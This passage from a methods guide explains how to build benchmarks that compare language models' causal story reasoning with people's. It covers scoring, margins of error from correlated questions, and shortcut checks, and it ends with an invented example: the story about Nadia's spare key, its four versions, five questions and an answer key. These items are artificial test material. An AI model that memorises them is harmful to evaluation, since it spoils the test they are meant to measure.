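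More capable models can also be less like people. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people averaged 71% on everyday causal reasoning, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2, but these two models' answers matched people's less closely. A novelist checking whether readers will guess the culprit needs a model that makes readers' mistakes, while someone who wants a summary of why a project failed needs the correct causes. A test can serve both if it reports accuracy and similarity to people's answers separately.

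### Scoring several valid answers

Many why-questions have more than one good answer. Kalbaliyev and Sirts (2022), in *Narrative Why-Question Answering*, give the example of a man who opens a box to take a slice of pizza. One could say he opened it because he was hungry, because he wanted pizza, because the pizza was inside, or because the box was closed. The first two answers are motives and the last two are circumstances. Hamilton and colleagues also say that "What caused this event?" has a range of reasonable answers, yet all but two of the benchmarks they surveyed accept only one.

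A more specific question, such as "What did he want?" for a motive or "What made it possible?" for a circumstance, removes some of the ambiguity. To handle the remaining ambiguity, scorers can use a list of causes and accept any wording that names one of them. If an answer names a cause that isn't on the list, they can add it if it passes the necessity test. Scorers also need instructions about motives and circumstances, since Kalbaliyev and Sirts warn that scorers may prefer one kind of cause to the other. People's and models' answers must go through the same process, and scorers shouldn't know which is which.

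Automatic scores based on shared words are a poor substitute for human judgement. Lal and colleagues found that such scores tracked people's judgements of validity only weakly, and that comparing an answer with more human answers helped only a little. For one of their trained models, 59% of answers took more than 90% of their words from the story, which can produce overlap without an explanation. A language model used as a judge is better at recognising paraphrases, but the one in the gap-filling experiment gave full marks to invented percentages. People should therefore also score a sample of the answers, including some that the judge accepted.

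When the target is the human answer, the score should reflect how much people vary. Suppose 60% of people say the man was hungry and 40% say the box was closed. Two people picked at random will give the same answer 52% of the time:

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

A model that always answers "he was hungry" will agree with a random person 60% of the time, which is more often than people agree with each other. This is fine if the model is meant to predict the most common answer, but not if it is meant to simulate a group of readers, because it never gives the second answer.

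### How many stories?

Answers about the same story tend to be right or wrong together, because a reader who misunderstands the plot will probably miss several questions. The within-story correlation, $\rho$, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if each story's answers are all right or all wrong. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard correction, which dates from 1965. With $N$ answers in total and $m$ questions per story, the answers are worth this many independent ones:

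$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Take 100 stories with five questions each and a correlation of 0.3. The 500 answers count as 500/2.2, or about 227. If a model gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{227}} \approx 0.052$$

or about 5 points either way. The table shows what happens with other numbers of stories and questions, keeping the correlation at 0.3 and the score at 80%.

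| Stories | Questions per story | Answers | Count as | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 299 | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 3.7 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 3.5 points |

Doubling the number of stories helps more than quadrupling the number of questions per story. With 100 stories and this correlation, the answers are equivalent to at most 333 independent answers, however many questions the researchers write.

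The correlation varies widely between tests, so it has to be estimated in a pilot study. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance test, many questions come from the same rule, and correcting for this raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual formulas understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, so the margins for 100 stories may be somewhat too small.

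Running a model again adds no stories. Miller separates the uncertainty in a score into two parts. If a model answers $n$ independent questions $K$ times each, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{questions}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}$$

Here $V_{\text{questions}}$ is how much the model's chance of a right answer varies between questions, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the random variation between runs on the same question. Running each question more times reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and the most that any number of runs can cut it is two thirds.

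The gain from repeated runs is even smaller when a model tends to repeat itself. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same answers ten times, and the ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The 82 runs of GPT-4 on *The Death Car* still tested only one story.

Writing four versions of each story allows a more precise comparison, although it doesn't increase the number of distinct stories. For each story, researchers can subtract the score on one version from the score on another, then average the differences across stories. This removes much of the variation caused by some stories being harder than others. Miller recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same questions, and it also works for comparing a model with people.

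### Checking for shortcuts

Before the main experiment, researchers should give models the questions without the stories to see whether they can guess the answers. This was one of the checks that exposed the weaknesses of Story Cloze. Kalbaliyev and Sirts describe the MCScript collection, whose question writers saw only a general scenario, such as an everyday activity, instead of the story. Some of its questions have the same answer whatever the story. More specific questions can fix this, but a correct guess doesn't show a flaw in the question when people would infer the same cause from a script, their knowledge of how such an activity usually goes.

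A simple classifier can also detect differences in wording or length between the versions. If it can identify the versions with a denied cause by style alone, the writers should revise them. The same writer should produce every version.

### Nadia's spare key

Here is an invented story with two gaps:

Nadia lived on the ground floor, below her friend Owen. On Monday she packed for a week by the sea. [First gap] She locked her door and left for the station. By Thursday the weather was very hot, and Owen saw through her window that her tomato plants were drooping. He unlocked her door and watered them. [Second gap]

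The gaps produce four versions:

| Version | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Before leaving, she put her only spare key in Owen's letterbox. | When she came home, she asked Owen for the magazine she had put in his letterbox. |
| Denied | Before leaving, she put her only spare key in her suitcase. | The same sentence about the magazine |
| Omitted | Before leaving, she put her only sun hat in her suitcase. | The same sentence about the magazine |
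| Told late | The same sentence about the sun hat | When she came home, she asked Owen for the spare key she had put in his letterbox. |

In the stated and late versions, Owen could unlock the door because Nadia had left him a key. In the omitted version, readers can infer something similar, because people often leave a key with a neighbour. In the denied version, he must have got in some other way, which the story doesn't explain.

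Everyone gets the same five questions, in this order:

1. Why did Owen go into Nadia's flat on Thursday?
2. How did Owen get a key to the flat?
3. If Nadia had kept the spare key with her, could Owen have unlocked the door?
4. What will probably be different about the plants on Friday?
5. Where did Nadia put her spare key before she left?

The instructions tell readers to use both the story and general knowledge, and to say so if the story leaves something unexplained. Each valid answer scores one point.

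| Question | Stated | Denied | Omitted | Told late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Motive | the plants were drooping, or he wanted to save them | same | same | same |
| 2. Unstated or stated cause | from Nadia | unexplained, or a different key | any plausible source, such as Nadia | from Nadia |
| 3. Necessity | probably not | yes, she kept it and he still got in | compare with people's answers | probably not |
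| 4. Consequence | they will have recovered | same | same | same |
| 5. Fact | Owen's letterbox | her suitcase | the story doesn't mention it | Owen's letterbox |

The first question could have been "Why did Owen water the plants?", but a model could answer that without the story by guessing that they were dry. The third question may need revision after a pilot study, since some people may answer "no" in the denied version because they think the story contains a mistake.

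On the second question, a model that always answers "Nadia gave him one" would be right in three of the four versions, so an average of 75% would be little evidence that a model had read the story. A better measure is how often readers name Nadia as the source in the stated version, minus how often they do so in the denied version. If 95% of people name her in the first and 15% in the second, their score is 80 points. A model that always names her scores zero.

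The fifth question helps explain a low score. If a model answers that the key was in the suitcase but also that Owen got it from Nadia, it has kept track of the key's location without using it. A model that gets both questions wrong may have lost track of the key. In the late version, the fifth question also tests whether the model used the last sentence, because a guess based on the script wouldn't include the letterbox. The magazine puts the word "letterbox" in every version, so a model that always answered "the letterbox" would be wrong in the denied and omitted versions.

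Researchers can also measure models' surprisal and people's reading times at "He unlocked her door". The omitted and late versions are identical up to that point, so a model's surprisal should be the same in both, and any difference would indicate an error in the procedure. Reading times should differ only by chance.

The other 99 stories need different plots, and in some of them the stated cause should be one that few readers would guess. For instance, Owen might have found the key in the street. Otherwise a model could do well on the stated and late versions by giving the usual cause every time.
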